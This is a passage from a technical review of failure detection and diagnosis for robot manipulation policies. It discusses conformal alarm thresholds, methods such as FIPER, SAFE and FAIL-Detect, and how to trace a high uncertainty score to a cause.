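For 20 rollouts and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the position is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 maximum scores. If the three highest are 2.6, 2.9 and 3.4, the threshold is 2.9.

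Suppose the robot succeeds in a 21st rollout under the same conditions. Nothing sets this rollout apart from the other 20, so its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. This probability is the same for any type of score. The rule uses maximum scores because a single score above the threshold sets off the alarm, however long the rollout lasts.

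A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 successful rollouts, and a rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99. With fewer, the position lies beyond the end of the list, so the rule gives no threshold. Römer and colleagues had ten rollouts for each real-robot task, which is enough for a rate of 10 per cent but not for the lower rates they also tested, down to 1 per cent.

The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 20 rollouts that the engineers might have collected. If their 20 rollouts happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. For about 7 per cent of all possible sets of 20, the true false-alarm rate is above 20 per cent.

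### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers false alarms on successful rollouts that resemble the earlier ones, but not missed failures, because the rule uses no failed rollouts. How many failures the alarm catches depends on the quality of the score. If engineers replaced the score with one random number per rollout, the rule would still keep false alarms below 10 per cent, but the alarm would catch only about 10 per cent of the failures.

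The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, even though new conditions are a main reason for having an alarm. The 21st rollout is equally likely to take any place in the ranking only if all 21 ran under the same conditions, a requirement statisticians call exchangeability. If somebody replaces the lamp above the shelf, the novelty score may rise in every rollout, and most successful rollouts may then set off the alarm.

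### Smoothing and moving thresholds

Because successful rollouts also contain brief spikes in the score, FIPER adds up the scores from the last several predictions and compares the sum with the threshold. Römer and colleagues found that an alarm based on the current prediction alone flagged most successful rollouts. When they added up all the scores since the start of the rollout, the alarm came much later. They concluded that this total mainly reflects the longer duration of failed rollouts.

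FIPER worked best with a window of 25 predictions for one of its two scores and 50 for the other. The longest rollout had 22 predictions in one of the five tasks and 38 in another, so at least one window covered the whole rollout in these tasks. FIPER may therefore also have benefited from the length of failed rollouts there.

Scores also change during a normal task. They may be low while the arm approaches the cup and higher during the grasp, so a single threshold high enough to allow for the grasp can miss a strange approach. A conformal band solves this with a threshold that changes over time. Engineers average the score curves of some of the successful rollouts and measure the largest deviation of each of the others from this average. They use these deviations to set a margin, which they add to the average curve. The guarantee still holds for the whole rollout.

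A more sensitive option is to set a separate threshold for each time step, based on the spread of scores at that step. This gives no guarantee about false alarms over the whole rollout, because each step adds another chance of one. Both moving thresholds also rely on successful rollouts following roughly the same schedule. If the arm takes two attempts to grasp the cup, the later steps happen late, and normal scores may cross the threshold.

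### FIPER's combined alarm

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores, random network distillation and action-chunk entropy, exceed their thresholds, because each alone gives false alarms for a different reason. The first rises in unfamiliar scenes, which a policy can often handle, and the second also rises when there are several good routes. Trouble is more likely when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions also scatter. Requiring both scores can't produce more false alarms than either score alone, so the conformal guarantee carries over.

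The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, a robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into place. The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, they changed the sizes or positions of objects. They also twisted the rope about its own axis, so it sprang back after the robot put it down. This twist isn't visible in the first camera image, so a check before the start would have missed it.

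The table gives averages over the five tasks. It shows alarm times as a share of the maximum time allowed for the task.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes falsely flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Single conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
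| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Single conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

FIPER's headline results come from the first row, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Entropy alone reached 0.74 and novelty alone 0.67, so combining them helps, though most of the performance comes from entropy. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.69. But the threshold in the first row has no guarantee, and it falsely flags about a third of successful rollouts. With the threshold that has a guarantee, FIPER misses 28 per cent of failures and warns later.

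Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than their target allowed. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 1 to 10 per cent, and the alarm falsely flagged 13 or 16 per cent of successful rollouts. They attribute this to the changed objects in many of the test rollouts, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also trained the novelty score and set the thresholds on the same successful rollouts, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

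FIPER's performance varied widely between tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.96 for the chair, 0.85 for the rope and 0.66 for sorting blocks, but the chair and rope figures each come from only 20 test rollouts. With the T-shaped object, FIPER flagged 98 per cent of the failures but also 56 per cent of the successes. The researchers chose the window lengths and type of threshold for every method based on their results across these same tasks, so all the methods might do somewhat worse on a new task.

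The 30 per cent is measured from the start of the task, as a share of the maximum time, so it doesn't show how long before a failure the alarm comes. If the robot has 60 seconds for a task, the alarm comes on average 18 seconds after the start, which is early if the cup falls at 40 seconds but useless if it fell at 12. Römer and colleagues also report timestep-wise accuracy, in which a caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. A failure caught at 30 per cent of the maximum time counts as 0.7. FIPER scored 0.65 on this measure, while a detector that never raises an alarm, or raises one at the start of every rollout, would score 0.5.

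### Detectors with and without failure data

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that engineers can't list every way a robot might fail, so their FAIL-Detect system, like FIPER, learns only from successes. In one simulated task, a single policy let a square nut slip early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted on its peg in several different ways.

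Xu and colleagues compared several scores, each with a conformal band and a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A novelty score was the most consistent. It comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise, and unfamiliar observations usually produce values too large for such noise. Computing this score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that draws 256 action chunks per step.

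Using the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots, but no single detector achieved these averages. The alarms often coincided with something a person could see, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or a fold going wrong. That makes them credible, but they would give an operator who is already watching little extra time.

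FAIL-Detect also tested thresholds from familiar conditions under changed ones. In simulation, the thresholds still worked well when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm during the rollout. In tests with a real two-armed robot, they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside the towel. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel for wiping up a spill, when it had trained only with white and grey ones. In these real-robot tests, most of the scores flagged most rollouts, including successful ones.

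Thresholds set from successful rollouts in the new conditions worked better, but somebody has to collect those rollouts first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes may have deserved the flag, because the robot was slow or jittery. That is a fair point for an operator who cares how the robot does the job, but it doesn't help one who only needs to know whether the towel will get folded.

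In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) instead train a detector on both successes and failures. They point out that a VLA constantly receives new instructions, so treating everything new as a failure would make an alarm useless. Their detector is a network with one or two layers. It turns the features that the VLA computes just before producing an action into a failure score. For training, people label only whether each rollout succeeded, not when it went wrong. A conformal band then sets the alarm threshold.

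The idea rests on a pattern that Gu and colleagues found in the internal features of a VLA. When they plotted these features for ten tasks, failing rollouts tended to end up in the same region. In one failed rollout, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot. A detector might therefore recognise failure in a task it has no examples of.

To test this, they trained SAFE on some tasks and evaluated it on others. On the new tasks in simulation, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, though other methods did slightly better in two of the four simulated settings. SAFE added less than a millisecond per prediction. Random network distillation fell from 0.75 on the training tasks to 0.66 on new ones, which supports the argument that novelty is a poor guide for a policy that is constantly given new tasks.

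The comparison doesn't show how much the failure data themselves contribute, because Gu and colleagues also gave failed rollouts to the novelty methods. Collecting the failure data for their real-robot experiment required the robot to fail 390 times, 30 times on each of 13 tasks. Such failures are tolerable when the robot is handling a plastic bowl, but not a kettle of hot water.

SAFE's guarantee also doesn't extend to new tasks, where SAFE should be most useful, because its threshold comes from successful rollouts of the training tasks. SAFE can still have a good AUROC on new tasks, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold that an alarm needs.

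### Two detectors from 2026

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, and let the robot try again. They use these rollouts both to train the detector and to set its threshold. If the robot later faces a cluttered table, its scores should look less unusual.

They measure success with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows the average score over nine target false-alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent. π0 and π0-FAST are two related VLAs.

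| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but with π0 on the real robot it does much worse than an alarm that goes off in every rollout. Such an alarm would be useless to an operator, but it scores well because about 58 per cent of these test rollouts failed. The averages also include false-alarm rates that hardly anyone would accept. At a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the F1 score with π0 on the real robot was only 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST.

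The choice of altered scenes matters too. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added many more kinds of alteration, such as different lighting and table textures, the results generally got worse. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change, and that it may still fail on changes unlike those they included. It would be sensible to include just the few changes likely in a particular workplace.

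*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the score instead of the threshold. It estimates the epistemic uncertainty of a trained flow-matching policy without training a second policy. The method uses a Laplace approximation to represent other plausible weights for the network's last layer, then estimates how much those weights would change the finished action.

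An earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates this variance because it treats the weights as varying independently at each step that turns noise into an action. Suppose there are ten steps, and a different set of weights would shift the action by 0.1 at each one. The same weights apply throughout, so the shifts add up to 1, and the variance is 1² = 1. If the shifts were independent, their variances would add up to only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. With 100 steps and shifts of 0.01, the total would be 0.01, so the estimated uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Coherent moment propagation avoids this by tracking how the unfinished action depends on the weights. In tests on three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6 to 23 per cent of the variance found by sampling thousands of networks, while the new method came within 0.2 per cent of it.

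To counter feature collapse in the last layer, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also feed the policy's embeddings of the image and instruction into the calculation. Making the instructions vaguer raised the score when it included these embeddings, but hardly changed it otherwise.

The alarm uses a conformal threshold set from 20 rollouts per task. On nine simulated household tasks that the π0.5 policy completed 30 to 70 per cent of the time, the better of the two versions had an accuracy of 0.794 and a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.643, and its alarm came at 47 per cent of the maximum time. This version did better than five other methods that work with a single trained policy, but on a different set of tasks, ensembles of two trained policies did better than it.

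Speed is the main obstacle. Each score took 1.85 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so an arm that predicts a new chunk every second would have to wait for each score. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues argue that the delay is worthwhile where a missed failure does more harm than a slow decision. This seems right for a robot that can pause safely before each movement, but not for one already carrying a full cup.

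### What one alarm means

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 rollouts and fails in 50 of them. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the failures and falsely flags 10 per cent of the successes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Success | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The operator gets 135 alarms, of which 40 are real, so a rollout with an alarm has about a 30 per cent chance of ending in failure. Most alarms are false even though the detector is fairly good, because there are 19 times as many successes as failures.

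A detector with a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent is meant to raise no alarm in 90 per cent of successful rollouts. The operator wants to know what share of alarms are failures, which also depends on how often the robot fails and how many failures the detector catches. Gu and colleagues encourage readers to confuse the two figures when they write that a score outside the band indicates failure with a "nominal confidence" of 1 − α, where α is the target rate.

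Most experiments use robots that fail often, which makes alarms look more informative than they would be with a reliable robot. In the real-robot experiment with SAFE, half the rollouts failed. If 500 of the 1,000 rollouts in the example failed, the same detector would give 450 alarms, 400 of them real. For the robot with 50 failures, FIPER's headline version would give about 379 alarms, only 46 of them (12 per cent) real. With the conformal band, it would give 188 alarms, 36 of them real.

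An alarm is still useful because, in the example, it raises the estimated chance of failure from 5 to 30 per cent. That is a good reason to look at the robot but not, on its own, to assume that it is failing. Whether the operator should also take over depends on how bad a failure would be compared with an interruption. The operator should first check whether the cup is still in the gripper, because the alarm may have come after the failure. An alarm that stays on for another second adds little evidence, since the smoothed score still includes most of the same predictions.

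The absence of an alarm predicts success more reliably than an alarm predicts failure, as only 10 of the 865 rollouts without an alarm fail. But those 10 are a fifth of all failures, and an operator who checks the robot only when the alarm sounds will miss them.

A run of alarms is harder to put down to chance than a single alarm. If 13.5 per cent of rollouts normally set off the alarm, three in a row should happen by chance only about once in 400 sets of three. The robot may be failing, or someone may have moved the camera or changed the lamp so that the old threshold no longer fits. The operator should then check the workplace, and the engineers may need to collect new successful rollouts before anyone can rely on the alarm again.

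## Tracing a high score to a cause

An operator who checks the workplace after an alarm still has to guess what to look at. The wrist camera may be dirty, the instruction may name a cup that isn't on the table, or the policy may be bad at this grasp. Several research groups have tried to trace the score to a cause. Researchers can test these explanations by creating a cause on purpose and checking whether the method identifies it, or by correcting the identified cause and checking whether the robot then succeeds. The second test is closer to what an operator does, but fewer researchers have tried it.

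### Which input is unfamiliar

Keller and colleagues' kernel score rises with distance from the training demonstrations. They compute it separately for four SmolVLA inputs: a camera facing the workspace, a camera on the wrist, the instruction, and the robot's state, which includes the gripper's reported position.

Keller and colleagues compute each score at two stages of the network. SmolVLA first turns each input into embeddings separately, so a score taken at this stage depends only on its own input. Later layers mix the inputs, so the embedding of the instruction also depends on the camera images. A score taken after mixing is still named after one input, but a change in any input can raise it. Because the scores have different scales, the researchers compare them as percentiles among normal observations, which would also be a sensible way to show them to an operator.

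To test the scores, they trained the policy on ten simulated household tasks and then changed one thing about the starting situation. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC before mixing, then after mixing. The AUROC here is the probability that a changed situation scores higher than an unchanged one from the same task.

| Change | Workspace camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
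| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.98 |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.98 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.69 |
| Instruction names absent objects | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.99 |

Before mixing, each of the first three changes raises exactly one score. This separation is expected, since a score computed only from the instruction can't react to a camera, but the result does show that each score reliably detects the change in its own input. After mixing, the scores are poor at locating a change. For example, blacking out the wrist camera raises the instruction score almost as much as the wrist score.

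The scores after mixing are needed for the last row, however. The instruction came from another training task and the scene was normal, so each was familiar on its own, and all four scores before mixing stayed at chance. The combination stood out only after mixing. An operator could therefore use both sets of scores. A high wrist score before mixing is a reason to look at the wrist camera. If all four scores before mixing are low and the mixed instruction score is high, the operator should compare the instruction with what is on the table.

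A faulty input doesn't always raise its own score. When Keller and colleagues froze the wrist image for 60 steps during a task, the wrist score before mixing had an AUROC of only 0.48, presumably because a frozen image still looks like a normal one. A high camera score also doesn't mean the camera is faulty. Moving the target object by 10 cm gave an AUROC of 0.92 for the wrist camera, and replacing the table's texture gave 0.89. A single typo in the instruction was as easy to detect as a translation into German, with an AUROC of 1.00 for both.

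The scores can also lead the operator to the wrong input. In another test, the researchers switched to a different familiar instruction mid-task. The instruction score before mixing stayed at 0.50. The state score reached 0.68 and the wrist score 0.63 because the robot had started to move in ways that didn't fit the scene. An operator who trusted these scores would have checked the arm and the camera, although the instruction was the cause.

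Keller and colleagues created the causes themselves, so their tests show what raises each score. They didn't correct a flagged input during a rollout to see whether the robot recovered. They suggest an operator could check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction, but caution that the scores don't establish which input caused a failure or which correction would help.

### Which feature of the input matters

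An operator who sees a high camera score still has to search the whole image for the cause. Outside robotics, *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLUE, a method for finding the features responsible for a model's uncertainty. It searches for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model certain. For the wine glass, CLUE might produce an image of a mug in the same place, with the missing stem and the new handle highlighted.

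CLUE uses a generative model that can turn a short code into an image. The search starts from the code of the actual image x₀ and adjusts it to minimise

H(x) + d(x, x₀)

where x is the image produced from the adjusted code, H is the model's uncertainty about x, and d is the distance between the two images. The search takes at most 35 steps. Adjusting the code rather than the pixels matters because pixel changes can remove the uncertainty without producing a meaningful image. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, following the uncertainty pixel by pixel led to something like noise, whereas CLUE produced a plausible digit with a corrected lower part.

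Antorán and colleagues give a good reason to explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. When a model is uncertain, its prediction may depend on chance details of its training, such as its random starting weights, and an explanation of the prediction will reflect those details too. If a robot arm's model is uncertain about how to grasp a glass, knowing what is unusual about the glass is probably more useful to the operator than knowing why the arm moved left.

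They also tested whether CLUE finds real sources of uncertainty or merely fools the model. They trained another generative model on real data and treated it as the true source of the data, so they could calculate how ambiguous each artificial input really was. CLUE did better than the earlier methods they compared it with. In a user study, it helped people predict which new inputs would make the model uncertain. This shows that people understood the score better, but not that they could use it to fix anything.

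An uncertain input can have several explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) searches within a fixed distance of the original code and returns a varied set of changes that each reduce the uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that summarises such changes for people who audit a model. With the wine glass, removing a reflection might reduce the uncertainty as much as replacing the stem. An operator shown only one of these changes might dim the lamp when the robot needed a different cup, or the reverse.

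CLUE would be hard to use on a working robot. It needs a generative model of everything the cameras normally see, and it must run a new search for each image. It also changes only the image, so someone would have to work out the corresponding physical change, make it, and let the robot try again to find out whether the highlighted feature was the problem.

### Ambiguous instruction or incapable policy

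An operator may not need to know which feature is unusual if the robot asks for the right kind of help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a system that distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the policy can't do. They call it uncertainty-aware policy steering, and it takes these steps:

1. The policy samples K possible movements, with K = 10 in the experiments.
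2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the outcome of each movement.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence.
4. The system merges descriptions that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
5. A second vision-language model estimates how probable it is that each option is what the user wants.
6. All options above a conformal threshold form the prediction set.

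One action chunk is too short for its outcome to be recognisable, so the policy and the world model alternate. The policy generates a chunk, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the policy generates the next chunk from the last predicted image.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to put a block into a hole. The sampled movements either fail or put the block into the back left or back right hole.

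| Instruction | Fails | Back left | Back right | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Put it in the hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Put it in the front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the prediction set for the first instruction contains only the back left hole, so the robot carries out that movement. The second set contains both back holes, so the robot asks which side the user means. The third set contains only "none of the above", so the robot asks a person to steer it. The system then uses the person's corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's actions.

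Unlike action-chunk entropy, this method isn't affected by a harmless choice of route. The sampled movements may pass the bottle on different sides but all be described as ending with the cup on the shelf. The prediction set then has one member, and the robot doesn't interrupt the operator.

The vision-language model's probabilities need some correction, because it tends to be overconfident. If all ten movements put the block into the right hole, a direct question to the model usually makes it choose that hole, even if the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore first ask the model what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. They then ask which option fits each possibility and combine the answers:

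P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) · P(intention | instruction)

If the user might be left-handed, "none of the above" now gets some of the probability. The researchers used 80 instructions to set the threshold so that the set should contain every correct option at least 85 per cent of the time. An earlier method required only one acceptable option in the set, so a robot could guess the side instead of asking.

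They tested the system on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. The table shows the success rates, with 20 trials per cell.

| Version | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Chooses among movements, never asks | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Can also ask questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
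| Also learns from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

When instructions are clear, most of the improvement comes from choosing among the sampled movements. Asking questions adds only one success in 20, compared with three in 20 when instructions are ambiguous.

The success rate doesn't credit the robot for correctly asking for help, so the errors are more informative. With ambiguous instructions for the cup, the version that never asks made a wrong movement in 8 of 20 trials. The version that can ask made a wrong movement in 2 and correctly asked for help in 5 others. After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded more often, but it made 4 wrong movements and never asked for help. The numbers are small, but this is a reason to check for overconfidence again after each round of training.

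People also had to steer less. With the cup, they steered for about 6 per cent of the time steps, compared with 16 per cent for a method that requests help whenever an ensemble of policies disagrees. With the block, the figures were 5 and 26 per cent. However, Yuan and colleagues count a question as one time step, which seems too little for an operator who has to stop other work to answer it.

The results for incapable cases rest on few examples. For the cup, only five of the 20 clear test instructions had no sampled movement that placed it correctly. The method also assumes, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, that the predicted images match what would really happen and that the descriptions are correct and complete. If the world model shows the cup standing in the bin when it would tip over, the robot may be confident and wrong, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this mistake.

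This is nevertheless one of the few methods whose diagnosis led people to help the robot. They answered the questions and corrected the movements, and the robot then succeeded more often. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement was due to the diagnosis. Policies retrained on corrections gathered by two other methods did worse, but they also lacked the step that chooses among sampled movements.

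### Progress, next event and variance in LM-X

Lou and colleagues instead built the explanation into the policy, LM-X. It is a VLA with about 6 billion parameters, trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed rollouts. It outputs an estimate of progress, a prediction of the next event and a variance for the action with every action chunk.

The progress signal is called return-to-go. During training, each step before the end counts as −1, and a failed attempt gets a large additional penalty C at the end. For a rollout that ends at step T, the target at step t is therefore

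R = −(T − t) for a success and R = −(T − t) − C for a failure

The target is −50 at fifty steps before a successful finish. The network estimates it from the camera images and the instruction, without the joint positions. A rising estimate should mean the task is advancing, and a falling estimate should mean something has gone wrong.

On seven real-robot tasks, the estimate's rank correlation with the target within each rollout averaged 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the target rises by one at every step, in successes and failures alike, so an estimate that only counted steps would reach a correlation of 1. A drop in the estimate when the robot makes a mistake would lower the correlation.

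The individual examples are more convincing. In one, the robot abandoned a yellow object without grasping it and turned to a green one, and the estimate fell at once. But the estimate also fell when the grippers left the camera's view and when the robot held a pear by its stem. Lou and colleagues concede that the stem grasp may have been secure and just hard to see. An operator who notices a drop should therefore look at the object before assuming that the robot is further from completing its task.

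The event signal, event-to-go, is a sequence of up to 60 actions that ends at the next meaningful moment, such as closing the gripper or lining up a part with its slot. It covers about two seconds, twice as long as an ordinary LM-X action chunk. If the predicted event leads to the wrong object, the policy may have chosen the wrong subgoal. If the event is right but the next actions go elsewhere, the policy may be carrying out the right plan badly. Lou and colleagues call these interpretations hypotheses that still need to be tested with intervention experiments. An operator would also need a display that turns the actions into a path or a picture of the goal.

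The variance is the policy's own estimate of how far its action may be off. LM-X predicts a variance at each step of turning noise into an action, carries it through to the finished action and averages it over the joints. It can also compute the variance for each arm separately. A peak in one arm suggests a problem with that arm's grasp, and simultaneous peaks in both suggest a problem with coordination. In one simulated task, the variance rose while the gripper wavered over a piece of bread and fell once the gripper closed.

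Lou and colleagues tested whether high variance identifies the action chunks with the largest errors, roughly the worst tenth. They measured average precision, the share of flagged chunks that are in that worst tenth, averaged over different thresholds. Variance scored 0.59, while random flagging would score about 0.10.

The warnings were based on the increase in variance from one step to the next. An alarm required three increases in a row above a threshold, set so that 10 per cent of successful rollouts raised a false alarm. Across ten failures on each of the seven tasks, the alarm came on average 1.54 seconds before the failure began, with task averages from 1.39 to 1.85 seconds. The same network without the large-scale training gave 0.93 seconds of warning.

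An average of 1.54 seconds could be enough for an automatic stop, but it is short for a person who first has to look up and understand the scene. Lou and colleagues don't report what share of failures the alarm caught, so it could have missed many. In their example, the warning came on while the robot aimed at a part and again as it began the insertion, but the robot then seated the part correctly. The operator would have had to recognise both warnings as a normal part of delicate work.

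According to the paper, the variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, certify safety on OOD inputs or give a probability of failure. A low variance is meaningful only in conditions like those of the training data, so it shouldn't reassure an operator about the wine glass.

They are less careful when they describe the signals as part of the policy's control. The progress estimate does feed into the actions, but the variance didn't influence them in the reported rollouts. In four of the seven real-robot tasks, the researchers also disconnected the event prediction from the part of the network that generates actions, because the connection helps some tasks and harms others. In simulation, for instance, success at opening a microwave was 62 per cent without the connection and 2 per cent with it. On the four real tasks, an operator could therefore see a predicted event that had no direct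 effect on the movement.

Training with all three signals improved the policy. In five simulated tasks, success rose from 63.6 per cent without the signals to 72.8 per cent when the researchers added them late in training and 79.6 per cent when they included them from the start. But a signal can improve training without being a faithful explanation. For example, the progress estimate might depend on whether a hand is visible. Lou and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

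The evaluation compares the signals with recorded actions, labelled events and the times at which failures began, but no operator tested them. Lou and colleagues suggest displaying progress, the next event and the variance, but they haven't measured whether people who saw this display would understand a robot's problem better or help it sooner.

### Failures described in words

An operator would understand a sentence such as "the gripper closed before it reached the handle" more easily than a graph. Several groups have trained vision-language models to produce such descriptions from camera images. The main obstacle is a shortage of recorded failures. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) creates failures by altering successful rollouts. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 5,202 real-robot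 rollouts and 58,128 questions and answers about them.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) objects that earlier trained models chose from a fixed list of failure types, which makes the explanation little more than a label. Its own model writes free text, which can describe unlisted failures but is harder to grade. Researchers often compare the text with a reference answer, and a sentence can resemble the reference even if it names the wrong hand.

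Some of these systems also try to correct the failure. In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model takes control every ten steps to check for a failure and outputs corrective movements if it finds one. Success rose by 8 percentage points with one strong VLA and by 4 with another. Pacaud and colleagues also report higher success with their model, and Zeng and colleagues found that theirs helped a real robot recover. These results are good evidence that the corrections help, but they don't test the descriptions of the failures separately. Moving back and trying again may work even if the stated reason for the failure is wrong.

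Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, tested the causes directly. In their simulation, a door opens only if one robot hand turns a key and holds it there while the other pushes the door hard enough. The force required is hidden. The simulator can replay every attempt exactly, so the researchers could correct one thing and leave everything else the same.

The researchers replayed 386 attempts with the wrong timing, too little force, or both. Correcting the timing opened the door in 127 of the 133 attempts where only the timing was wrong. Pushing harder opened it in 81 of the 134 where only the force was too low. In the 119 attempts with both problems, correcting the timing alone opened the door 3 times, pushing harder alone never opened it, and doing both opened it 81 times. For these attempts, a description that named only one cause would be true but almost useless.

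The same experiment shows how much a description can depend on the wording of the question. Bonin and colleagues gave a vision-language model two camera images and asked in three different wordings whether a particular hand had been late. Across the wordings, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 for the hand with the key and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the pushing hand. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state identified the late hand with an AUROC of about 0.98 in both cases, so the information was present even when a wording failed to elicit it. An operator who gets a confident answer should perhaps rephrase the question and ask again before acting on it.

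The choice of sensor also affects which causes can be identified. A force sensor on the pushing hand detected that hand's delay, with an AUROC of 0.97, but not the other hand's. When the hand holding the key was late, the force readings looked the same as those from a push that was too weak, so a repair based on that sensor would have made the robot push harder unnecessarily. Readings from the joints of both arms identified either delay about as well as images from three cameras did, with far less computation.

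One cause was undetectable by any of these sensors. When the hand with the key was late, the recording couldn't show whether the push would also have been too weak, because the push was never tested against the required force. Any statement about it would have been a guess. Bonin and colleagues' repair method works around this by checking only whether the two hands acted at the same time. It makes the matching correction and, if that fails, corrects both timing and force. Within two tries, it repaired 297 of the 386 attempts. A method that knew the true cause repaired just as many, with fewer second tries, while one that always named a single cause repaired 211. So when a robot can't determine the cause, a list of the remaining possibilities and a sensible order in which to try them is more useful to the operator than one confident explanation.

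## What a score cannot explain

All of these attempts to find a cause begin with a high score, but a score can be high while the robot works normally and low while it fails. A score that does well in published comparisons may also be little use to an operator watching one robot do one task.

### Novelty is not failure

When Keller and colleagues altered camera images, instructions and objects in simulation, they measured how much each change reduced the robot's success rate and how well their scores detected it. Changes that the scores detected more easily generally reduced success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. The kernel score computed close to the action output detected some changes almost perfectly that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, and it detected others just as well that made the robot fail every time. It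 detected some changes to the scene only moderately well, although they lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

An operator who ranks problems by this score will get some of them in the wrong order. The score had an AUROC of 0.97 for a typo in the instruction and 0.82 for a target object 10 cm out of place, but most people would probably check the object first.

The kernel score depends only on distance from the demonstrations, so it can't show whether the policy can handle what is new. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on lift-and-place tasks, reports that novelty detectors tend to declare failure too early in an attempt. Römer and colleagues note that recent policies can often handle brief or mild novelty, which is why FIPER doesn't rely on novelty alone.

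### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch a model's errors, and that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a poor substitute. To find out what a perfect OOD detector would achieve, they simulated one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every familiar one, which was possible because they knew which images were OOD. They tested it with two types of image classifier and 27 sets of new or altered images.

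Even with images of things outside the classifier's categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. With altered images, the detector also rejected many correct answers. For example, one level of brightening reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent, so rejecting every brightened image would be unnecessary four times out of five. Guérin and colleagues found that the monitor that caught the most errors wasn't clearly better than the others at detecting out-of-distribution images.

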